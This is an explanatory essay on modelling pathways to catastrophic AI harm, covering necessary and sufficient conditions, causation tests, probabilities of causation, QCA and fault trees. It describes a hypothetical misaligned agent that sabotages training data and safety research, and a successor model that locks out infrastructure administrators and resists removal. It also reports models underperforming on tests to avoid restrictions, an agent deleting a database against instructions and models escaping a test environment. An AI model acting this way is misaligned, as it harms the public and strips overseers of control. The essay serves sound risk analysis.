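# Precursors, Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions for Catastrophic AI Harm

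## Hazards, harms and the conditions between them

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe usually break the route to it into events and conditions. They then ask which of these are necessary for the catastrophe, which combinations would be sufficient, and which someone could observe early. Nuclear power and aviation had already built much of their safety work on this method, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) credit it with part of the improvement in those industries' safety in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

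### A pathway in six steps

Suppose that events run as follows.

1. An AI company lets AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do most of the research on its next model.
2. One of these agents is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of the people who built it. The company's tests have not revealed this.
3. The agent tampers with the next model's training data, or slows the safety research on it. The new model turns out to be misaligned too, and more capable than the agent.
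4. Operators of hospitals, ports and other infrastructure buy the new model and give it control of their computer systems.
5. The model locks the human administrators out and resists their attempts to remove it.
6. Services slow to a crawl. People die and businesses fail before technicians manage to take the systems offline, and recovery is slow.

The first three steps follow *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which describes a "misalignment cycle" in which each misaligned generation of models helps produce a more capable one. The lock-out and the slow recovery come from a 2025 scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, one of many that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) analysed for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The combined sequence is an illustration, not a forecast.

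A hazard is a source of possible harm, in this case a model able and inclined to seize computer systems. Harm is the damage that people actually suffer, such as deaths and lost livelihoods. A pathway is whatever leads from the hazard to the harm. Analysts often study a pathway by naming one harmful outcome, called the top event, and tracing its causes backwards. An example of a top event is "Hospital and port systems fail across a whole country for more than a week".

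An event happens at a particular time, as the tampering and the lock-out do. A condition is a state that lasts, such as the agent's misalignment or the model's access to port computers. The two can be closely related, as when the decision to install the model (an event) creates the access (a condition). The difference matters in practice because an inspector can check today whether a condition holds, but can't inspect an event until it has occurred.

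*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A dangerous capability is therefore a source of risk, not yet a risk itself. Touzet and colleagues criticize published assessments for often stopping at capability scores. A risk model describes the pathways from hazard to harm, and a high score on a hacking test is an input to it. The score alone is not enough to determine who would use the skill, against what target, or how much damage would follow.

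### How much harm is catastrophic

Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of a society or larger that is hard to stop once it has begun. There is no agreed numerical threshold for it. Stix and colleagues use two scales, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the damage is to interrupt). They take their lower boundary from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. US law describes a far more severe kind of event, one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The most severe kind is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

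Stix and colleagues drew on 130 works to extract 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the damage in dollars, and these rough estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction, while the other eight caused enormous damage that people could eventually contain. The team used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so its chart cannot show whether the largest harms are the hardest to stop.

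The choice of top event changes what an analyst has to explain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three extreme endpoints: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which people might survive in material comfort. The six-step pathway above ends in a slow recovery and reaches none of them. To extend it to extinction, an analyst would have to show not only that AI could cause severe disruption, but also why intervention fails and why dispersed populations in very different circumstances could not survive or adapt.

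### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person or group intends the harm and an AI system helps cause it. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage. It estimates that the attackers would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has yet caused. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the AI system in such a case may work exactly as its makers intended. The relevant conditions therefore include facts about people, such as whether a group with the motive and the resources exists.

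Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and regaining control is very hard or impossible, a definition close to the one in the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Other definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that would cover a coding agent that deleted a company's production database against instructions. Stix and colleagues cite this incident but don't count it as loss of control, because the damage was limited and people could easily stop the agent.

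Misuse can lead to loss of control, so the two categories overlap. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system could instruct it to resist interference and ignore all later requests, including that person's own. Some pathways begin with a careless organisation, or with competitors who each deploy too early, rather than with a malicious user or a system that resists control.

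Losing control need not be catastrophic either. The 2025 report observes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing. Loss of control may therefore be an intermediate step that precedes the harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) instead counts losing control as a psychological harm in itself, to be prevented whatever follows. An analyst has to choose between these views before diagramming the causes, because "people lose control of an AI system" and "people lose control and millions die" are different top events with different causes.

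Researchers distinguish active from passive loss of control. In an active case, the AI system undermines oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. The model that locks out hospital administrators is an active case.

In a passive case, people stop exercising oversight. Suppose a government lets an AI system allocate its health budget. The decisions arrive too fast and rest on too much data for officials to check, and since the results look good, the officials stop trying. Neighbouring governments do the same, and nobody wants to fall behind. After some years, no one remains who could do the work without the system. The 2025 report lists the same causes: decisions too opaque, complex or fast to supervise, competitive pressure to delegate, and excessive trust. Psychologists have documented many cases of people relying complacently on automated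 recommendations. The system doesn't have to deceive anyone or be cleverer than people for this to happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI far below that level can already cause individuals and groups to lose some of their control.

Most research concerns active cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) leaves passive cases out of its review, and Bengio and colleagues set them aside in a footnote to their chapter on loss of control. If a list of dangerous capabilities is drawn only from active cases, a model could lack every capability on it and still be involved in a passive case.

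### Capability and propensity

A capability is what an AI system can do, while a propensity is what it tends to do. According to Stix and colleagues, capabilities appear under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, and propensities appear in ordinary use, with the usual safeguards running. For example, a model has the capability to write working malicious software if it can do so when prompted by an expert. It has the propensity if it tends to do so unasked in ordinary use, such as in a customer's office.

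Bengio and colleagues list three factors needed for active loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. In the six-step pathway, the new model's skill at taking over computers would not have led to harm if the model had been well behaved, or if the ports had never connected it. A harmful propensity is not sufficient by itself either. Uuk and colleagues say that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people may also be able to control an unaligned one through sufficient safety measures.

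Researchers divide the problem in different ways. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) draws on criminology and uses three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring. It treats evasion as a separate factor, whereas Bengio and colleagues include it among the capabilities. The framework does not include the deployment environment as a factor.

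Capability and propensity call for different evidence. One success proves a capability, but a propensity shows only in a pattern of behaviour, which may differ inside and outside the laboratory because leading models can now often recognise that they are being tested. The two can also be hard to tell apart, since a poor test result that looks like inability can be due to propensity. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

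### Three meanings of "precursor"

Safety engineers use the word "precursor" loosely, and three of its meanings need separate names. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop of people from aviation, nuclear power, health care and other fields, records that some participants meant the events immediately before an accident. Others included shifts in an organisation's culture, and some added large events outside the organisation. The workshop's main report, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), uses a definition broad enough to cover "conditions, events, and sequences".

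A precursor condition is a lasting state, such as a capability, that forms part of a pathway to harm and is observable before the harm occurs. One example is a model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Older definitions fit such cases badly. NASA, in a definition that Gnoni, Marais and Saleh quote, treats a precursor as an anomaly, an "off-nominal occurrence or condition" that signals a more serious problem ahead. This definition suits reactors and spacecraft, where danger usually involves a departure from normal operation. But an AI model that is good at finding software flaws may be working exactly as designed, and its developer may advertise the skill.

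A precursor event is an actual incident that completed part of a pathway to a worse outcome. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (BTPM, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). The models exploited a software flaw unknown to OpenAI, so the event also showed that the condition in the previous paragraph already held.

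A leading indicator changes before a harm occurs but is not part of the pathway that leads to it. For example, complaints about AI agents might increase in the months before a serious accident because wider use of agents produces more complaints and more chances for an accident. If a company closed its complaints office, it would lose the indicator but the danger would stay the same. Removing a capability or an access right, by contrast, can block the pathway. Some cases fall in between. The workshop report gives the example of organisational culture, which may not be part of any particular accident scenario but can still make accidents more or less likely.

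### Why analysts reason from conditions

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, as an insurer can with car crashes, because none has happened, and a record of human extinctions could never exist. Engineers who lack an accident record can sometimes estimate risk from the design instead. With a bridge, they know what each part is for and can calculate the load at which it fails. Touzet and colleagues explain that this method doesn't work for AI either, because developers train today's models on data instead of assembling them from parts they understand, and so have no full blueprint from which to derive the models' behaviour.

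The remaining option is to study the pieces separately. The workshop report cites the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that breaking a question into parts typically improves judgement, especially when uncertainty is high. Different experts can take different parts, each with a suitable method, and errors in one part may offset errors in another. But the errors may all be biased in the same direction if every expert shares the same mistaken picture of the system. The method also covers only pathways that somebody has thought of. Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues (2013), in *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs*, value precursors partly because an unexpected incident can expose a sequence that earlier analysis overlooked.

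A list of conditions is most directly useful for choosing what to prevent. If port operators never grant the model administrator rights, it cannot use those rights to lock people out. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where people deploy a system, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it is allowed to do. People can impose these limits today, even though experts still disagree about which capabilities would be enough for loss of control. Blocking one route may leave others open, though. For example, a model without administrator rights might steal a password.

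Conditions that nobody can remove, or that nobody wants to remove because they are useful, may be worth monitoring. For example, a developer may be unwilling to give up a model's programming skill but can test each new version for the ability to copy itself to outside computers, and decide beforehand which results would halt a release.

The remaining use of necessary conditions is to argue that a system is safe for now. If a pathway requires some capability, and tests show that the model lacks it, then the model cannot complete that pathway yet. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument, called an inability safety case, about scheming, the pursuit of goals by evading oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the company tested the model in isolation, while at least one pathway to severe harm draws on the whole system around the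 model, including its memory, its tools and the software that coordinates its work. The system may have a capability that the model lacks, and the argument has to be made again for each new version.

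## What makes a condition necessary or sufficient

An argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks some capability works only if the harm cannot happen without that capability. A condition N is necessary for an outcome E if E never occurs without N. A condition S is sufficient for E if E occurs whenever S is present. Logicians write these claims as E → N and S → E, where the arrow means "if ... then".

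If a condition N is necessary for a harm E, then the absence of N is sufficient for the absence of E, so removing N is certain to prevent the harm. Removing a condition that is sufficient but not necessary may not prevent the harm, which could still come about in another way.

Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer's intentions is sufficient but not necessary for control. This means misalignment is necessary but not sufficient for loss of control. Guaranteeing alignment would therefore rule out loss of control, at least as they define it.

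### Outcome, period and background

Whether alignment is sufficient for control depends on how control is defined. Uuk and colleagues mean control by the developer, and they point out that alignment with the developer can reduce a user's control, since the system may refuse what the user asks. Alignment is also not sufficient if loss of control includes passive cases, because officials may stop checking even a well-behaved budgeting system.

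An outcome has more necessary conditions when it is described more narrowly. Administrator rights are necessary for "a model uses its administrator rights to shut the country's ports" but not for "the country's ports shut", which can happen without any AI system. An analyst can therefore make almost any condition necessary by including it in the description of the outcome.

Whether a condition is necessary or sufficient also depends on the period considered. Suppose a hospital has generators with three days of fuel. A power cut alone is not sufficient to leave it without electricity within a day, but a week-long cut with no fuel deliveries is sufficient to do so within that week. Similarly, a condition that is necessary for a catastrophe by 2030 may not be necessary for one to happen ever, because people have longer to find another route to it.

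Finally, each claim holds against a background that the analyst takes for granted, which Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, calls the causal field. His example is the question "What causes influenza?" The virus can be the answer if the field is human beings in general, but not if the field is people among whom the virus is already present, because it doesn't distinguish those who fall ill from those who stay well. Mackie considers it largely arbitrary whether to treat a feature as a condition or as part of the field, but it cannot be both at once.

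Without some such background, hardly any condition would be sufficient for an outcome. For example, a short circuit next to dry straw would not be sufficient for a fire, because a nuclear explosion could destroy the Earth a moment later. Mackie answers that such an explosion would take us outside the field in which we were asking about the fire.

In the claim about alignment, the background includes how capable the system is. Uuk and colleagues note in a footnote that safety measures adequate for one system may not be adequate for a more capable one, and that researchers dispute whether any would be adequate for a highly capable one. Misalignment might therefore be sufficient for loss of control in later models even if it isn't in today's.

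### Logical, causal and practical necessity

Some conditions are necessary because of what words mean, which is called logical necessity. For example, a widow must have been married, and an AI accident must involve an AI system. No observation could refute these claims, and they provide no information about how accidents happen.

Causal necessity depends on how the world works. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus, which is necessary for yellow fever. He notes that this is not true by definition, because one can identify the virus and the disease independently. The virus isn't sufficient for the disease, since people who have recovered from it are immune and others can get immunity artificially.

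A condition is practically necessary if a particular group, with its current means, cannot bring about the outcome without it. For example, a small criminal gang that can't recruit enough programmers might need an AI system to write its malicious software, but a government that employs thousands of programmers would not. A condition can also stop being practically necessary when a cheaper method appears. If an analyst mistakes practical necessity for causal necessity, people may keep relying on a safeguard after it has stopped working.

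The distinction also affects the claim about alignment. A developer could instruct a system to ignore all later instructions, including the developer's own. If the system obeys, it is out of control while doing exactly what its developer intended. Defenders of the claim could reply that alignment means following the developer's present intentions, not past ones. That may be a sensible definition, but with enough such revisions the claim becomes true by definition and is no longer a prediction about how AI systems will behave.

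Many necessary conditions are trivial. A fire needs oxygen, yet no investigator would name oxygen as the cause of a house fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* says that oxygen over England, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were all probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. Electricity is likewise necessary for an AI accident, but it is also present when AI systems run without one, so it doesn't help to explain why an accident occurred.

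A necessary condition is trivial when it is present almost everywhere in the field, whether or not the outcome occurs. The same condition can be trivial in one field and informative in another. In a factory that keeps oxygen away from a flammable material, an oxygen leak would be the obvious explanation for a fire. Trivial conditions can still be useful for prevention. Electricity explains very little about an AI accident, but being able to cut the power to a particular data centre may be a good safeguard.

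### Parts of a sufficient set

Most things people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient. Mackie imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know it was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place.

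What they mean, according to Mackie, is that the short circuit completed a set of conditions. Let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler. Together A, B and C are sufficient for the fire, and no one of them is redundant. Other sets, such as D, E and F, would also be sufficient. The fire occurs if and only if at least one complete set is present:

(A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or ...

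Mackie calls A an INUS condition. A is *insufficient* for the fire by itself, but *necessary* to its set. The set is *unnecessary*, since another set could have started the fire, but it is *sufficient*. Engineers who draw fault trees call the smallest sufficient sets minimal cut sets.

The new model's misalignment in the six-step pathway fits this pattern. It is insufficient on its own, because nothing happens if no hospital or port gives the model access. It is a necessary part of a set of conditions that also includes that access and the technicians' inability to remove the model quickly. The set is not necessary for a national outage, since criminals might cause one using a model that obeys them. The set is sufficient if the analyst has listed everything that matters.

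By "necessary" in the acronym, Mackie means only that the rest of the set would not be enough without A. Something else might take A's place. An electrician who repairs the wiring prevents a fire from that short circuit, but an oil stove could still ignite the same flammable material. Removing the material would prevent both fires. A condition that belongs to every sufficient set is necessary for the outcome itself, so removing it prevents the outcome.

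An INUS claim doesn't require knowledge of the whole formula. People know that eating sweets causes tooth decay, although they can't list every other factor involved or every other way teeth decay. Similarly, researchers can have good reasons to think misalignment contributes to some route to catastrophe before they can describe the rest of that route.

Contributors that are each necessary for a harm may not be sufficient together. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight properties of AI systems that are identified in threat models as necessary contributors to loss of control. They declined to combine their findings into one overall estimate, because nobody knows whether the eight together would be sufficient and there is no validated model of how they combine.

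Mackie's formula also covers some things that are not causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) discusses factory hooters in Manchester that sound at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home. If nothing else could have set the hooters off, their sound guarantees that it is five o'clock, so the sound is part of a set of conditions sufficient for the Londoners to leave. But the Londoners would still leave if the hooters were silent. A leading indicator of AI accidents, such as a rise in complaints, can fit the formula in the same way. Mackie later required that a cause be fixed before its effect is, though he did not think his account of this succeeded.

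### Two causes, each enough alone

Courts use the simpler "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Such an act was necessary for the harm in the circumstances.

The "but for" test fails when each of two causes would have been enough alone, a situation called overdetermination. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, discusses cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire was necessary, so under the test neither caused the destruction. Wright calls this conclusion absurd, and courts reject it.

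Another of his examples involves a neglected safeguard. A chain can hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until the chain can hold only 150, and Carol, who doesn't know about the rust, hangs 220 pounds on it. The chain breaks at the rusty link. Carol's load would have broken the chain even if Bob had maintained it, and the rusty link would have broken even if Carol had loaded the chain only to its 200-pound limit. An accident inquiry that relied on the "but for" test would therefore find that neither the poor maintenance nor the overloading caused the break.

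One reply is to describe the harm more precisely, since each fire may have been necessary for the house to burn at exactly that time and in that way. This works in some cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that describing effects precisely enough to remove every counterexample seems to make everything cause everything else.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a better solution in 1959, which Wright developed into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition contributed to an outcome if and only if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that condition.

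In the case of the merged fires, the first fire, the oxygen, the fuel along the fire's route and the standing house formed a sufficient set without the second fire. That set would not have been sufficient without the first fire, so the first fire contributed. By the same reasoning, the second did too. Requiring each element to be necessary for the set's sufficiency excludes irrelevant facts, such as a pink ribbon in the hair of the person who lit the fire.

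Now suppose the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. Lawyers call this preemption. The second fire could have burned down the house only if the house was still standing when it arrived, and that condition was not met. Only the first fire passes the NESS test, which agrees with ordinary judgement.

The test also covers contributions that are too small to matter alone. In an American case from 1904, 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek and together ruined a neighbour's property, though no single discharge was enough to do any damage. Suppose that 20 equal discharges would have been enough to ruin the property. Then no single discharge was necessary, since 25 others remained, and none was sufficient. But each discharge belongs to a set of 20 that is sufficient but would not be without it, so each contributed. Many companies that each deploy AI systems slightly too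 early could cause harm in the same way.

Mackie thought that when two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, the ordinary concept of a cause does not make clear whether either bullet caused his death. His account of what causes a particular event normally requires that only one complete set of sufficient conditions was present, whereas the NESS test allows several.

The "but for" test still matters for prevention. Both fires contributed to the destruction, but a fire crew that put out only one would not have saved the house. An investigator who has used the NESS test to list contributors still has to ask which of them would have changed the result if removed. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) gives a formal definition that combines the NESS test with a condition about making a difference.

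Whether a harm would have happened without a given condition depends on what would have happened instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor drowns for lack of one. Whether the sailor would otherwise have survived depends on whether heavy seas would have destroyed the preserver anyway, and on whether anyone would have thrown it in time. A similar problem arises when criminals use an AI system in an attack. "Without the AI system" could mean with no AI at all, with last year's model or with a hired expert, and the attack might fail in one of these situations and succeed in another.

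### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

A condition often raises the chance of a harm without being strictly necessary or sufficient. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for such cases, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how to estimate them from data.

- The probability of necessity (PN) concerns cases in which both the condition and the harm occurred. It is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the condition.
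- The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns cases in which neither occurred. It is the probability that the harm would have occurred if the condition had been present.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) covers all cases. It is the probability that the harm would occur with the condition and would not occur without it.

The probability that a condition was necessary or sufficient for a harm can't be observed directly, because each case happens only once, either with the condition or without it. It can be calculated under two assumptions. Exogeneity means that cases with the condition have the same underlying risk as cases without it, as if the condition had been assigned at random. Monotonicity means that the condition never prevents a harm that would otherwise have occurred.

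Write p₁ for the probability of harm with the condition and p₀ for the probability without it. Under both assumptions,

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

PNS = p₁ − p₀

Suppose 10,000 companies give their AI agents administrator rights and 400 of them have a serious outage within a year, so p₁ is 0.04. Suppose also that another 10,000 companies do not grant these rights and 100 of them have such an outage, so p₀ is 0.01. Then the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.03 / 0.99, or about 0.03, and the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0.03.

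A condition can be necessary for most of the harm that occurs and still be far from sufficient. In the first group, about 100 of the 400 outages would have happened without the rights, so the rights were necessary for the other 300, or three quarters. In the second group, 9,900 companies had no outage, and granting the rights would have caused one in about 300 of them, or only about 3%.

If monotonicity fails, the data show only that PN is between 0.75 and 1 and PS is between about 0.030 and 0.040. For example, agents with administrator rights might also repair some faults that would have led to outages. Fewer of the outages in the first group would then have happened anyway, so the rights would account for more of them.

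A failure of exogeneity can distort the estimate more. Suppose the companies that grant the rights are generally careless, and would have had an outage with probability 0.03 even without granting them. PN is then (0.04 − 0.03) / 0.04, or 0.25. The outage figures for the two groups are the same as before, but most of the outages in the first group would now have happened anyway.

Tian and Pearl show that combining experiments with ordinary observation can be more informative than using either alone. In their hypothetical lawsuit, a plaintiff claims that a company's drug killed a patient. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who did not take it. Among patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment alone suggests a probability of necessity (PN) of only 0.125.

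But the experiment also implies that if none of the 2,000 patients in the second study had taken the drug, about 28 would have died. In fact, 28 non-users died, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The drug therefore killed both users who died, and PN is 1. The experiment was misleading on its own because terminally ill patients avoided the drug when they had a choice. A controlled test of an AI system could mislead in the same way about accidents among the people who choose to use it.

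Knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the ranges further, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a way to do this.

Tian and Pearl note that the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are too crude for processes with several stages, such as the six-step pathway, where the analysis has to include the route from cause to effect. They also say that using PN and PS to guide decisions requires stable underlying conditions. That is a reasonable assumption for a patient's genes over the course of a treatment, but less so for an economy or for AI models, which developers replace every few months.

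### Testing the claims with cases

In principle, a single case is enough to refute a strict claim of necessity or sufficiency. A condition is not necessary if the outcome has occurred without it, and a claim of sufficiency is false if all the conditions in the claim have been present without the outcome.

| | Outcome occurred | Outcome did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition present** | Fits both claims | Refutes sufficiency |
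| **Condition absent** | Refutes necessity | Fits both claims |

Someone defending a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient can always dismiss a counterexample by saying that it was not a true example of the outcome, or that it fell outside the intended background conditions. Researchers therefore need to specify the outcome, period and background conditions before they look at the cases.

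The social scientist Charles Ragin built qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) around these comparisons. According to *Which interventions optimize antibiotic prescribing in primary care in England?*, he developed it to compare political systems, where the events of interest were too few for regression and similar statistical techniques. Researchers choose an outcome and a handful of conditions, then score each case. A condition is either present or absent in the simplest version, but in the "fuzzy" version it can be partly present, with a score between 0 and 1.

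Next, researchers build a truth table with one row for each possible combination of conditions. A table with k conditions has 2ᵏ rows, so 3 conditions give 8 rows and 10 give 1,024. Many rows will contain no cases. Researchers call these rows remainders, and the data give no direct evidence about what would happen under those combinations.

They then simplify the table. Suppose outages occurred at companies where agents had administrator rights and no human approved their actions, whether or not the companies had backups. The lack of backups made no difference, so the researchers drop it. *Why do water quality monitoring programs succeed or fail?*, which applies QCA to water testing in sub-Saharan Africa, describes repeating this comparison across all cases until no redundant condition remains. The result is a list of combinations, much like Mackie's formula.

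Real data contain errors and odd cases, so in QCA a single exception doesn't rule out treating a condition as necessary or sufficient. Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, treats consistency scores as fundamental to the method. For sufficiency, consistency is the share of cases with the combination of conditions in which the outcome occurred. For necessity, it is the share of cases with the outcome in which the condition was present. The usual thresholds are 0.8 for sufficiency and 0.9 for necessity, according to *Increasing medication assisted treatment in rural primary care practice*, a QCA of medical practices in Colorado.

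In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 12 had an outage. Ten companies combined administrator rights with a lack of human approval, and 9 of those had an outage. The combination's consistency for sufficiency is 9 out of 10, or 0.9, which passes. Its consistency for necessity is 9 out of 12, or 0.75, which fails. Electricity was present in all 12 outages, so it has a perfect score for necessity.

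A second measure, coverage, helps identify trivial conditions like electricity. For a necessary condition, coverage is the share of cases with the condition in which the outcome occurred. All 100 companies had electricity and only 12 had an outage, so electricity's coverage is 0.12. Low coverage doesn't always mean a condition is trivial, and researchers have to judge whether it is from what they know of the subject.

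The management researcher Jan Dul developed necessary condition analysis for conditions that come in degrees. Researchers plot each case on a chart, with the level of the condition on the horizontal axis and the level of the outcome on the vertical axis. If a high level of the outcome requires a high level of the condition, the upper left corner of the chart is empty. Researchers then draw a "ceiling" line along the edge of the empty corner, unlike a regression line, which runs through the middle of the points. The larger the empty area is relative to the area where points could have fallen, the more the condition constrains the outcome.

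Researchers can use the ceiling line to make claims such as "no outage lasted more than a day unless the agent could reach at least half of the company's computers". They can also shuffle the data many times to see how often an empty corner that large would appear by chance. A single unusual case in the corner can still move the line.

### When no catastrophe is on record

None of these methods can test whether a condition is necessary for an AI catastrophe, because that requires cases in which the catastrophe occurred. Without such cases, every claim of necessity is consistent with the record, however implausible. Claims of sufficiency are easier to refute. For example, the claim that certain conditions guarantee a catastrophe within a year is false if all of them have been present for two years without one.

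Researchers can still challenge a claim of necessity with a thought experiment in which the outcome occurs without the condition. For example, if the story of the government that hands its health budget to an AI system is credible, deception by the AI system is not necessary for loss of control in the broad sense. Each step has to be possible given what people know about technology and institutions, and critics can dispute any of them. Failing to think of a counterexample is much weaker evidence that a condition is necessary, since researchers may just lack the imagination to find one.

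Researchers can also reason by analogy. The dinosaurs died out only once, so there is no record of repeated meteor strikes each followed by their extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a rich enough background theory, together with facts about the particular case, may still allow us to infer such a singular event. For AI, researchers can draw on ordinary outages, cyberattacks and other disasters, but these help only as far as the same mechanisms operate at a much larger scale. From a power cut that engineers can repair in an afternoon, researchers may learn how an attacker gets into a grid, but they will learn little about whether a society could cope with a week without power.

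Researchers can also build a simulated company or network, see what an AI system does there, and add or remove conditions at will, which is impossible with a historical disaster. The weakness is that simulations may not be realistic. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they reviewed had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the same results outside the experiment. For the most dangerous properties, they think researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test responsibly. Weak evidence of a capability may therefore reflect the limits of safe testing rather than the capability's absence. Simulations can also overstate the danger. One that omitted the port operators' manual controls might make a set of conditions look sufficient when staff in a real port could take over by hand.

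## How a fault tree turns conditions into combinations

In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories also had to study a disaster with no past cases, the accidental launch of a Minuteman nuclear missile. They developed the fault tree, a diagram for tracing an unwanted outcome back through its causes. In *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, Andrews and Lunt trace the idea to Watson, an engineer working on the missile's launch control system.

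### From missiles to reactors

Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* extended the Bell method to a later version of the missile. Seven contractors, including Boeing, were to draw trees for their own equipment, and one of them would combine these into a tree for the whole weapon. In the plan's sample tree, the final launch sequence might start by mistake, or random faults might trigger the launch steps without any command. The sequence might also start partway through, after random faults had completed the steps it skipped. An analyst who studied mistaken commands and random faults separately would have missed this combination.

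The method became more widely known through nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. A reactor has thousands of safety components. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed calculating the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures and combining them into one overall estimate.

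The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of reactors, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its document number. By the NRC's own account, the project took three years, cost $3 million and greatly improved fault-tree methods, but limited data made its calculations uncertain. The executive summary nevertheless presented very low accident probabilities with great confidence.

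Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the group had no reason to believe that the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* also concluded that the study understated the uncertainty, with error bars too small by a factor of 13, and that its average estimate of the risk was probably 12 times too high.

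The NRC told its staff to use the method cautiously. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had drawn attention to small losses of coolant and to operator error. Both contributed to the accident, and interest in the method revived. The study's list of ways a reactor could fail had proved useful even though its probabilities were poorly supported.

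Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) write in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA from calculating such risks again until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Building the tree

Suppose a company trains and releases an AI model, and an analyst wants to know how the model could cause a national disaster. The fault tree and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

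The analyst first defines the top event. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) tell analysts to state precisely what the fault is and when it occurs, and to enlarge the box in the diagram if the description doesn't fit. "AI catastrophe" would be too vague, because nobody could tell which causes belonged under it. A better top event, T, is "Within two years of the model's release, an attack carried out by the model shuts down hospital and port systems across a whole country for more than a week".

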